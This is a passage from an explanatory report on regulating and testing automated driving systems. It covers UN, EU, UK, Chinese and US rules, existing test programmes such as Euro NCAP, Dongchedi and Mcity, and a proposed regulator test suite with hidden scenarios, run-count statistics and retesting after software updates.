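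|---|---|---|
| The system detects pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles | Detection results for 5,000 recorded pedestrians, including how long each miss lasted | How many were children, and how many appeared at night? |
| The car brakes in time whenever a competent driver would | 10,000 simulated runs and 60 track runs with a dummy | Does the simulator reproduce the real car's delays? |
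| The tests cover the streets where the car will drive | A list of hazards from crash records and test drives | How many new hazards appeared in the last month of driving? |
| The car stops safely if a camera fails | Track runs with one camera disconnected | Where does it stop, and can an ambulance get past? |

The detection results support only the first claim. If they are excellent but the car brakes late on the track, the safety case fails.

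The second claim needs a definition of a competent driver. UNECE, the UN body that hosts the forum, says that an ADS must drive at least as well as a competent driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft guidance treats the "competent and careful" driver as a general concept and asks manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply it. This seems to leave the choice of reference driver model largely to the manufacturer. The choice can decide the result, since the same cut-in crash can be preventable under one of the two simulated drivers in UN Regulation No. 157 and unpreventable under the other.

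Manufacturers must provide evidence from simulation, track tests and public roads, and show that their simulator is credible. It is less clear how many tests are enough. The regulation refers to "sufficient" testing of the fallback response, which is what the system does when it can't continue normally. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal for explaining "sufficient". The proposal encourages manufacturers to justify their choice of scenarios and the total number, but removes references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. An assessor would still need statistics to judge the justification. At 95% confidence, 30 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as almost 10%, and 300 with a rate as high as 1%.

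### Tests chosen by the assessor

The assessor chooses the scenarios for *confirmatory tests*, which check the manufacturer's results. Under another Commission proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the choice depends on the driving feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. The assessor may also consider how the system works and what the manufacturer claims about it. The tests can be inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, and some can take place in simulation.

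Testing a car outside its operational design domain shows whether the car recognises that it has left that domain. A system designed for dry weather should respond to heavy rain by stopping safely or handing over to a driver.

SAE International proposed going further by letting assessors request more tests if they noticed that a situation was missing from the manufacturer's evidence, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Assessors could also vary the starting conditions, parameter ranges or environment. For example, if the manufacturer always tested the pedestrian behind the van at 20 metres and 36 km/h, the car would have about 1.2 seconds to react before it had to brake at 6 metres per second squared. If an assessor shortened the distance to 17 metres, the car would have less than 0.9 seconds, so one that takes a second to react would fail despite passing all the manufacturer's tests.

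Confirmatory tests are better at exposing inaccurate results than at finding forgotten hazards. GlobalAutoRegs describes a second SAE proposal, in which these tests are meant to verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's own testing, except for road tests that nobody can repeat exactly. An assessor who starts from the safety case may overlook the same hazards as the manufacturer, and the gaps in Waymo's database of situations show that even a systematic list can miss many. A confirmatory test in the manufacturer's simulator would also share that simulator's flaws.

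### Monitoring after approval

Manufacturers have to monitor their cars in service, report on how they perform and equip them with a data recorder. Monitoring can reveal failures that are too rare to appear in any test programme, but only after they have happened on public roads.

What regulators learn from the reports depends on what counts as a failure. A July 2026 proposal for the guidance, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, deals with cars that fail to reach a mitigated risk condition. It refers to the response defined in the manufacturer's safety case and removes provisions about where the car chooses to stop. The negotiators postponed the question of collisions partly caused by a badly chosen stopping place. If a robotaxi blocked an ambulance by stopping exactly as its safety case describes, the incident might not count as this kind of failure, though it could be reportable for another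 reason.

Regulators also want warning signs that appear before crashes. The European Commission tested some on the SHRP2 recordings of human drivers, which include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUC of 0.832. These results only weakly support using the two measures to monitor automated fleets, because distinguishing a crash from normal driving is easier than predicting which fleet will crash more often.

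A paper on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained network as a new version that needs to be validated and assessed again before cars receive it. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed auditing how companies develop and change their AI, which would avoid repeating the approval for every model update. That would be faster, but an audit of procedures might not reveal that retraining had made the car drive worse.

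### Few fixed pass marks

In March 2026, Japan's representative, a co-chair of the group that drafted the new rules, told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Regulation 157 could include a formula for cut-ins because it covers only lane-keeping on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, whereas the new rules have to cover everything from motorway driving to robotaxis.

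The annexes contain some numbers. The June amendment to the GTR requires recording images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it, and mentions deceleration limits in a table on fallbacks. It also replaces the provisional values in another table with examples. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists similar changes in the adopted text of Regulation 185. These numbers help authorities reconstruct an incident or recognise an abrupt stop, but they don't set a maximum crash rate.

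In September 2026, the UK pointed out that Regulation 185 contains some requirements with no assessment method and some assessments that don't correspond to any requirement. Two authorities could therefore assess the same system differently, even though countries are supposed to recognise each other's approvals.

The guidance document should reduce such differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a table that sets the regulatory text beside explanations and examples. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, but the guidance won't be binding, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Seven members, including the US, the EU and China, have also asked the forum to authorise a second phase of work on both sets of rules at its November 2026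 session. They want the final draft amendments by January 2029.

### Why there is no minimum detection score

CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), a statement by Europe's association of automotive suppliers, describes the rules as strictly technology-neutral. Requiring a minimum mAP or NDS would not be neutral, because an end-to-end system may not produce the bounding boxes needed to calculate them. A manufacturer with a modular stack can use detection scores in its safety case, but it still needs evidence that the whole car drives safely.

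In October 2026, a paper from the UK and its approval agency, the VCA, considered approving a complete ADS separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do with tyres and lights. A supplier could then avoid repeating the same assessments for every carmaker that buys its system. The paper suggests still validating the system in vehicles, and warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

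### The European Union

The EU has had its own rules since 2022. According to the preamble to its regulation, on EUR-Lex, automated systems are too complex for performance requirements and tests alone, so manufacturers must also document that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation lists traffic scenarios to consider and principles for deriving others from the ODD. Until 2026, driverless vehicles could get EU approval only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year.

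In March 2026, the European Commission opened the way to unlimited numbers of vehicles for one automated driving use, valet parking, and added tests for it. In one test, the assessor places an object in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. The car must stop, then continue once the path is clear. Valet parking systems may not exceed 30 km/h, and they must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in their path. This rule is realistic only at low speed. A car that responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 8.3 metres to stop from 30 km/h, but only 1.5 metres from 10 km/h.

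Even for these tests, the approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria. The manufacturer specifies the test object, called the *smallest relevant object*, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. This is close to a perception requirement, but taken literally it is circular, because a system that couldn't detect a toddler could be tested with a larger object. The authority can prevent this by asking for additional conditions or scenarios. To pass, the car must stop as well as detect the object.

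The EU will have to decide how Regulation 185 fits with these rules. EU law can either require compliance with a UN regulation or accept it as an alternative to the EU's own requirements (European Commission, 2025).

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and to make Britain's roads safer overall. In the Act, the phrase is a legal standard, distinct from the simulated driver of the same name in Regulation 157, and the Act gives no reaction time or braking force.

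To be authorised as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally. A car that regularly ran red lights on empty streets would have trouble meeting the legal condition, even if it never crashed. The Act applies these tests to the vehicle's driving, so a detection score could only be supporting evidence. Authorisation is separate from type approval, so approval under Regulation 185 wouldn't be enough on its own. In June 2025, the government said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

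### China

China published its first mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on July 30, 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 1, 2027, and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must carry out simulation, field and road tests.

The standard follows the UN approach but adds detail. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide its author compiled with the help of language models, describes an inspection that combines a review of the manufacturer's safety file with confirmation tests. Outside testers use existing national standards for simulation, track and road tests. The system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. Some requirements are more specific. For example, if the person in a level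 3 car doesn't take over when asked, the car must be able to change lanes to reach the roadside. It may stop in its own lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

China is also preparing a mandatory test of whether automated cars obey traffic rules. Under a draft traffic law, a qualified institution would have to test a vehicle before its manufacturer could get permission to produce it. This would be closer to a driving test than anything in the UN approach. As of late November 2026, neither the law nor the test standard was final.

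These requirements concern how the vehicle drives and how the manufacturer manages safety, and the guide does not mention a minimum score for a perception module. In November 2026, the committee responsible for vehicle standards published draft voluntary guidance on testing end-to-end systems, with comments due by December 10.

### The United States

No US federal agency approves an ADS before it goes on sale. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, so that a manufacturer and the government can run the same test and get the same result. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply. An objective standard works well for brakes, because it can specify a speed and a maximum stopping distance. It is much harder to write one for a safety case, since two competent assessors can disagree about whether a risk is unreasonable.

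The US supported the GTR but may not make the whole text mandatory. In January 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on whether the draft conflicted with existing federal standards. In July, it began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, according to its presentation to the UN working group. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety management, safety cases, driving competencies and validation methods. The comment period runs until July 31, 2027. Federal law would not require manufacturers to follow the resulting guidance.

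NHTSA's main powers apply once the cars are on the road. It collects crash reports, investigates defects and oversees recalls, as it did over how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses. States can also restrict where driverless cars operate. In November 2026, for example, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, as Fortune reported. There is no federal approval that a manufacturer could earn with a detection score or a safety case. Its strongest evidence is therefore its record on public roads, which it can build only by operating cars there.

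## What a standard test suite for regulators would need

The new rules leave most of the choice of tests to manufacturers and assessors. Henry Liu and Greg McGuire, who lead the work at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, want driverless cars in the US to pass a common test. In The Hill's *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver’s test*, they point out that every new human driver has to pass a driving test. They cite a survey in which only 13% of drivers said they would trust a ride in a self-driving car, and argue that a shared benchmark would help build trust. A common test would also let regulators rely less on the manufacturer's own argument that its car is safe, and the company could keep its software secret. According to the Beijing city government's drafting note for its planned track-test standard, common procedures also make results comparable.

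Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, rejects the comparison with human drivers in *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric* (2020). A 12-year-old who drives perfectly still can't get a licence, because the test measures basic skills and the age limit is a rough guarantee of judgement in situations the test leaves out. Nobody knows how to test a car for that judgement, and no set of tests can cover every situation, so Koopman wants proof that the company followed a rigorous engineering process. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he told Congress that conforming to the industry's own safety standards was the only viable way to achieve safety.

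A common test also has to suit systems with different operational design domains (ODDs), and developers can tune their cars to pass tests that never change. Liu and colleagues partly accept both points. They don't claim that Mcity's scenarios cover all urban driving, and they randomise the traffic in one part of the test to make it harder to game.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Liu is asking for minimum standards of basic skill, according to Transport Topics' *Expert Proposes Driver's Test for Autonomous Vehicles*, and Koopman says a road test should be part of certification. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, praises the UN rules for including both uniform testing and a safety case.

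This combination makes sense because a failed test is much more informative than a passed one. If a car hits a pedestrian in a simple scenario, no safety case should outweigh that, but a regulator who sees the car avoid her still knows little about how it would behave in situations outside the test.

### Tests that already exist

Euro NCAP's assisted-driving test covers level 2 cars, so it includes the driver. One score, Assistance Competence, covers how clearly the manufacturer explains the system's limits, whether the car checks that the driver is holding the wheel, and how easily the driver can override the steering. It also covers speed-limit detection and cruise control. The other score, Safety Backup, covers how well the car avoids collisions and what it does when a sensor is blocked or the driver stops responding.

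Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) gives results for nine cars. The Tesla Model S had the highest Safety Backup score, 94%, and the MG ZS had the lowest, 62%, yet both were rated "Moderate" overall. Tesla scored only 30% for Assistance Competence, partly because Euro NCAP considers the name "Autopilot" misleading. That criticism is fair for a driver-assistance system, because a driver who trusts it too much is a hazard, but most of the Assistance Competence score would be meaningless for a driverless car.

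The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has also added pass/fail tests to its car-rating programme (*Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*). These tests, too, cover only driver assistance.

In July 2025, the Chinese car website Dongchedi published a much harder test of driver-assistance systems. It closed a highway and ran 36 cars through six situations, including a stopped car that comes into view when the vehicle ahead changes lanes and a boar running across the road. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) reports 44 passes in 183 highway runs (24%) and 103 passes in 233 runs through nine city scenarios (44%).

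The test revealed problems that testing emergency braking alone could miss. According to Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025), some cars that had passed Dongchedi's earlier braking tests seemed to do worse with driver assistance switched on. The Xiaomi SU7 signalled emergency braking for the stationary car, briefly stopped slowing down, then braked again and crashed.

Dongchedi's results are weak evidence about which car is best because, according to iChongqing, each car ran each scenario only once. Two Tesla models each passed five of the six highway scenarios, but the Model X drove into roadworks and the Model 3 hit the boar. If two identical cars each avoid a crash 80% of the time, a single run of each will give different results 32% of the time.

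Some cars also missed scenarios because of damage. In some of the harder scenarios, Dongchedi used only the best car from each brand, which probably raised the pass rate. According to Bridging News, Dongchedi said the results applied only to those specific scenarios, not to the systems' overall ability.

Mcity's Driver Licensing Test for driverless cars has 14 scenarios, which represent 71.5% of crashes in the kind of city driving it covers. Within each scenario, Liu and colleagues vary the starting distance and speed of the other road user and calculate how hard the car would have to brake. They leave out cases that need almost no braking and cases that no human driver in their data could have handled. The car drives each remaining case three times, and a single collision fails the whole test.

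In simulation, the open-source system Autoware passed 499 of 723 cases but only 6 of the 14 scenarios. The table shows five of them.

| Scenario | Cases | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 50 |
| Pedestrian crosses elsewhere | 33 | 7 |
| Vehicle cuts in | 46 | 32 |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the lane | 51 | 0 |
| Traffic light | 40 | 40 |

In one failed case, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start, but Autoware braked late and never harder than 2.5 metres per second squared. Poor detection can't explain this, because Autoware received the true positions of all road users.

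The second part of Mcity's test, the Driving Intelligence Test, places the car in randomised traffic to estimate its crash rate. It also revealed that Autoware got stuck in a roundabout only when another vehicle edged in at a particular position, a fault that fixed scenarios would probably have missed. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

Beijing's market regulator has drafted a track test for passenger cars too. Its *Technical specification for closed test site of intelligent connected vehicle* includes a section on driverless operation and an overall pass condition.

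### Choosing scenarios for each ODD

A regulator could keep one library of scenarios, label each with its road type, speed, weather and road users, and select those within a system's operational design domain (ODD). The China Road Traffic Safety Association's draft standard, *Requirement and method of simulation test for compliance with traffic rules* (2025), takes a similar approach. It lists 12 kinds of driving behaviour, from overtaking to following a police officer's directions, and the tester selects the items that cover the conditions the system is designed for. If those conditions prevent the car from reaching a scenario's starting point, for example because it can't drive fast enough, the tester records the scenario as not applicable.

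This approach rewards a narrow ODD, because a company whose car drives badly in rain could exclude rain and avoid every wet-road test. That is acceptable only if the car doesn't drive in rain, so the suite should always include tests at the boundary, such as a shower that starts halfway through a trip. China's draft traffic law would require manufacturers to prevent anyone from switching on the system outside its design conditions, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

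The published result should also state how many scenarios applied to the system. A system that passed all 40 of its scenarios has shown less than one that passed all 90 of its own, but regulators can still compare the two on the scenarios they share.

### Keeping part of the test hidden

Developers need public tests to find and fix faults, but they can also tune a car to pass those tests. The regulator could publish the range of each parameter and keep the exact values secret. For the pedestrian behind the van, it might announce that the car will travel at 20 to 50 km/h and that she will appear 10 to 40 metres ahead. After the company submitted its software, the regulator would draw the values at random, excluding combinations in which no driver could stop. The Chinese draft prohibits changes to the system during testing, which would keep a company from adjusting the software between runs.

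Random values aren't enough if the type of situation is familiar. A network might learn to slow down for parked vans but not for a parked bus or a skip. The regulator therefore also needs some secret types of situation, like the changed routes in Fail2Drive.

If a system passes 98% of public scenarios but only 80% of equally difficult hidden ones, its developer has probably tuned it to the public set. The regulator could check that the two sets are equally difficult by running a reference driver model through both.

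A hidden scenario doesn't stay hidden for long, because on a track the company's own cameras record it. The regulator would have to move used scenarios into the public set and keep writing new ones. This would also let a company that fails a hidden scenario study it, fix the cause, and take the next test with different scenarios.

### Traffic rules that a program can check

People can't watch thousands of simulated drives, so a program has to detect most violations. The program needs exact conditions, but traffic laws leave details to a police officer's judgement.

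A simplified rule for school buses might be that a car must not pass a stopped bus while its red lights are flashing. A program could record a violation if any part of the car passes the near end of the bus while the lights are on, provided that the car had room to stop when they came on:

*D* ≥ *vr* + *v*²/2*a*

where *D* is the distance to the bus at that moment, *v* is the car's speed, *r* is the response time allowed and *a* is the braking expected.

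Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and is 40 metres behind the bus when the red lights come on. With a response time of 1 second and braking at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 27 metres to stop. If it drives past the bus, the program records a violation.

If the car is only 22 metres away, the same rule excuses it. But if the regulator expects braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs only 18 metres to stop, and driving past is a violation again. The law probably doesn't specify a braking rate, so someone has to choose one. School buses usually flash amber lights before the red ones, so a regulator could reasonably expect a car to be slowing down already.

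Besides this formula, the program needs the road layout and a version of the rule for each state, because many US states don't require oncoming traffic to stop if a median divides the road. It also has to get the status of the bus's lights from the simulator or the test crew. If it relied on the car's own detections, it would miss violations by a car that failed to notice the bus.

Rules can also conflict. Koopman gives the example of a truck broken down on a two-lane road. Drivers routinely cross the double yellow line to pass it when no traffic is coming, even though this breaks the usual rule. A test program without an exception for such cases would favour a car that waits behind the truck for hours.

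The Chinese draft assesses driving automatically against digitised traffic rules from the Ministry of Public Security. A person reviews the final result, and traffic police decide disputed cases. For each violation, the test report gives the start and end times and the article of law that the car broke, so the manufacturer can check the finding against the recording. Mcity has so far included only one traffic-law scenario, stopping at a red light.

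### An interface for every architecture

Some end-to-end systems don't list the objects they detect, so the suite has to measure the car's motion, lights, horn and any messages to the people inside.

Testing a car without data from its software is simplest on a track. When Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla with its Full Self-Driving system, they attached only a precise satellite positioning unit to the car and needed no data from Tesla's software. Low robotic platforms carried a dummy car and a dummy child into the Tesla's path. The Tesla passed all ten test cases.

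Simulation is harder because the system also needs input. The Chinese draft specifies a uniform data format in which the simulator sends the system the positions of road users and the state of traffic lights. This tests the planning stage of a modular stack but skips perception. A network trained on camera images couldn't use such data. A suite for both architectures has to simulate raw sensor data for each car's own arrangement of cameras, radar and lidar. This costs more and makes the result depend on how realistic the simulated data is. Testers could still send object data to a modular stack as an extra test, to find out whether a failure came from perception or planning.

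The manufacturer should supply the controller that turns plans into steering and braking, since Bench2Drive's default controller affected the performance the benchmark was meant to measure. The simulated world should also keep moving while the system computes, as the real world does.

### How many runs are enough

If a system passes *n* randomly chosen runs without a failure, the lowest pass rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

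*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs, all passed | Pass rate shown |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

A car that fails an average of one run in eight still has a 7% chance of passing 20 runs out of 20. Showing with 95% confidence that a car passes at least 99% of runs takes 299 runs without a failure.

The runs also have to differ, because a simulator that repeats exactly the same drive 299 times provides no more evidence than a single run.

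Both Mcity and the Chinese draft use at least three runs per case because a system may behave differently each time. But if a car crashes in 20% of runs of a case, there is a 51% chance that three runs will include no crash. Across the whole test, however, Mcity's rule is very strict. A car with a one-in-1,000 chance of crashing in any run would have an 89% chance of at least one crash in the 2,169 runs that 723 cases require.

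A rule that allows no failures rejects many good systems. A car with a true pass rate of 99.9% has only a 74% chance of passing 299 runs in a row. If the regulator instead requires 628 runs and allows two failures, passing the test still demonstrates a pass rate of at least 99%, but this car passes about 97% of the time.

A pass is weaker evidence if the manufacturer can repeat the test. A car that passes 90% of runs has a 12% chance of passing 20 in a row. If its manufacturer can take the 20-run test five times and report the best result, that chance rises to 48%. Regulators should therefore count every attempt and require a documented change to the car before allowing another.

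A track crew that manages 20 runs a day needs 15 working days for 299 runs, and would need three years to repeat them for 50 scenarios. Most runs therefore have to be simulated, with a smaller number done on a track to check the simulated results. Guidance from the University of York concludes that some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary, because simulation is less suited to showing that a system can cope with unknown triggers.

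### Separate results for safety, rules and progress

A standard test suite would need to report crashes, traffic violations and progress separately, with a threshold for each. Koopman and Widen argue that an acceptably safe car has to meet several criteria at once, including a lower overall risk than human driving, no shift of risk onto vulnerable people and no negligent driving. If a regulator adds such measures together, a car that illegally passes school buses can still score well because it rarely hits other vehicles.

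A test suite needs to measure whether the car makes progress, which is the easiest requirement to overlook. Liu and colleagues reasonably exclude drives in which the car gets stuck from their crash-rate estimate, but a test suite should still penalise a car that regularly blocks a roundabout. The Chinese draft's pass criteria don't include finishing the route. They cover traffic violations, crashes for which the car is at least equally to blame, and dangerous behaviour such as needless hard braking.

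A useful report would give the number of failures alongside the number of chances to fail, such as two illegal passes in 300 encounters with stopped school buses. It would also separate results by type of road user, so that good results with cars don't hide poor results with cyclists.

### Retesting after updates

A test result applies only to the software version tested. Electrek suggests that the two Teslas in Dongchedi's test may have been running different versions, which would make their results even harder to compare. The Chinese draft requires testers to record the version and configuration of both the driving system and the simulator.

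How much to retest depends on what changed. A new design for the passenger's screen needs little or no retesting, but a retrained network needs the whole simulated suite again, including new hidden scenarios, because its behaviour may have changed in any situation. The regulator could add track tests if the simulated results differ noticeably from the previous version's.

Regulators can learn the most about an update by running the old and new versions on the same scenarios. Suppose the old version fails 20 of 1,000. The new one passes 12 of those but fails five that the old one passed, so it fails 13 in total and the pass rate rises from 98% to 98.7%. But if all five new failures involve cyclists, the update may have made the car more dangerous to them, and the regulator should ask for an explanation before approving it.

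China's mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 systems addresses updates through the manufacturer's procedures. Manufacturers need a safety management system that covers over-the-air updates, and regulators can review it periodically (Xiao and Ge, 2026, *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*).

### Checking the suite against the road

No one has shown, for any of the suites described here, that cars with better results crash less on public roads. To test this, regulators would need scores and crash rates for several fleets, but in the US only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Even with data from five operators, crash rates could vary more with where the cars drive than with their scores.

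After each crash or serious violation, regulators could look for a similar scenario in the suite. If there is none, the suite has a gap. If there is one and the car failed it, the pass mark was too low. If the car passed it, the test was probably unrealistic or had too few runs. In a 2018 paper, Koopman and Michael Wagner similarly recommended using more realistic tests to check the assumptions behind simpler ones, rather than only repeating some of the same tests.

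China may soon have much of the necessary data. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* notes that the country is drafting a mandatory standard for reporting safety events to a national platform. Under the draft traffic law, the manufacturer would also be responsible for violations committed while the system is driving, so police records would show how many violations each company's cars commit. To calculate a rate, regulators would still need the mileage or the number of situations in which the rule applied.

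### Who sets the thresholds, holds the scenarios and pays

Engineers can calculate how many test runs are needed to demonstrate a 99% pass rate, but whether 99% is good enough is a political decision. The test suite also needs numerical definitions of legal phrases, such as the qualified and attentive driver in China's new standard.

Mcity's risk levels offer a starting point because they come from records of how hard human drivers brake. A regulator could allow no collisions in cases that most drivers handle with ordinary braking, and compare the car with a reference driver model in cases that need emergency braking.

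Companies will want a say in the tests, and they know the technology best. The organisations drafting Beijing's track test include subsidiaries of Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, along with universities and a police research institute. The companies' involvement probably makes the tests more practical, but they have an interest in tests their own cars can pass. They could help write the scenarios while the regulator sets the pass marks and publishes its reasons.

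The hidden scenarios should stay with the regulator or a public body that doesn't sell services to manufacturers. If commercial laboratories held them, a laboratory that gave its customers hints would attract more business. The regulator could instead send the laboratory a random selection on the day of the test. Countries could share the cost of writing new scenarios, although each additional country makes a leak more likely.

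Public money, industry fees or both could pay for the tests. Euro NCAP is backed by several European governments as well as motoring, consumer and insurance organisations, so it doesn't depend on carmakers alone. In the Chinese draft's report template, a company commissions the test of its own vehicle, which gives the laboratory a reason to please that company. Liu and McGuire would let companies or third parties run Mcity's tests at any suitable site, and manufacturers would then certify their own cars. That would fit US law and be quick to introduce, but it would give up some of the independence that makes a common test attractive. As a compromise, manufacturers could pay a fixed fee to the regulator, which would choose the laboratory.
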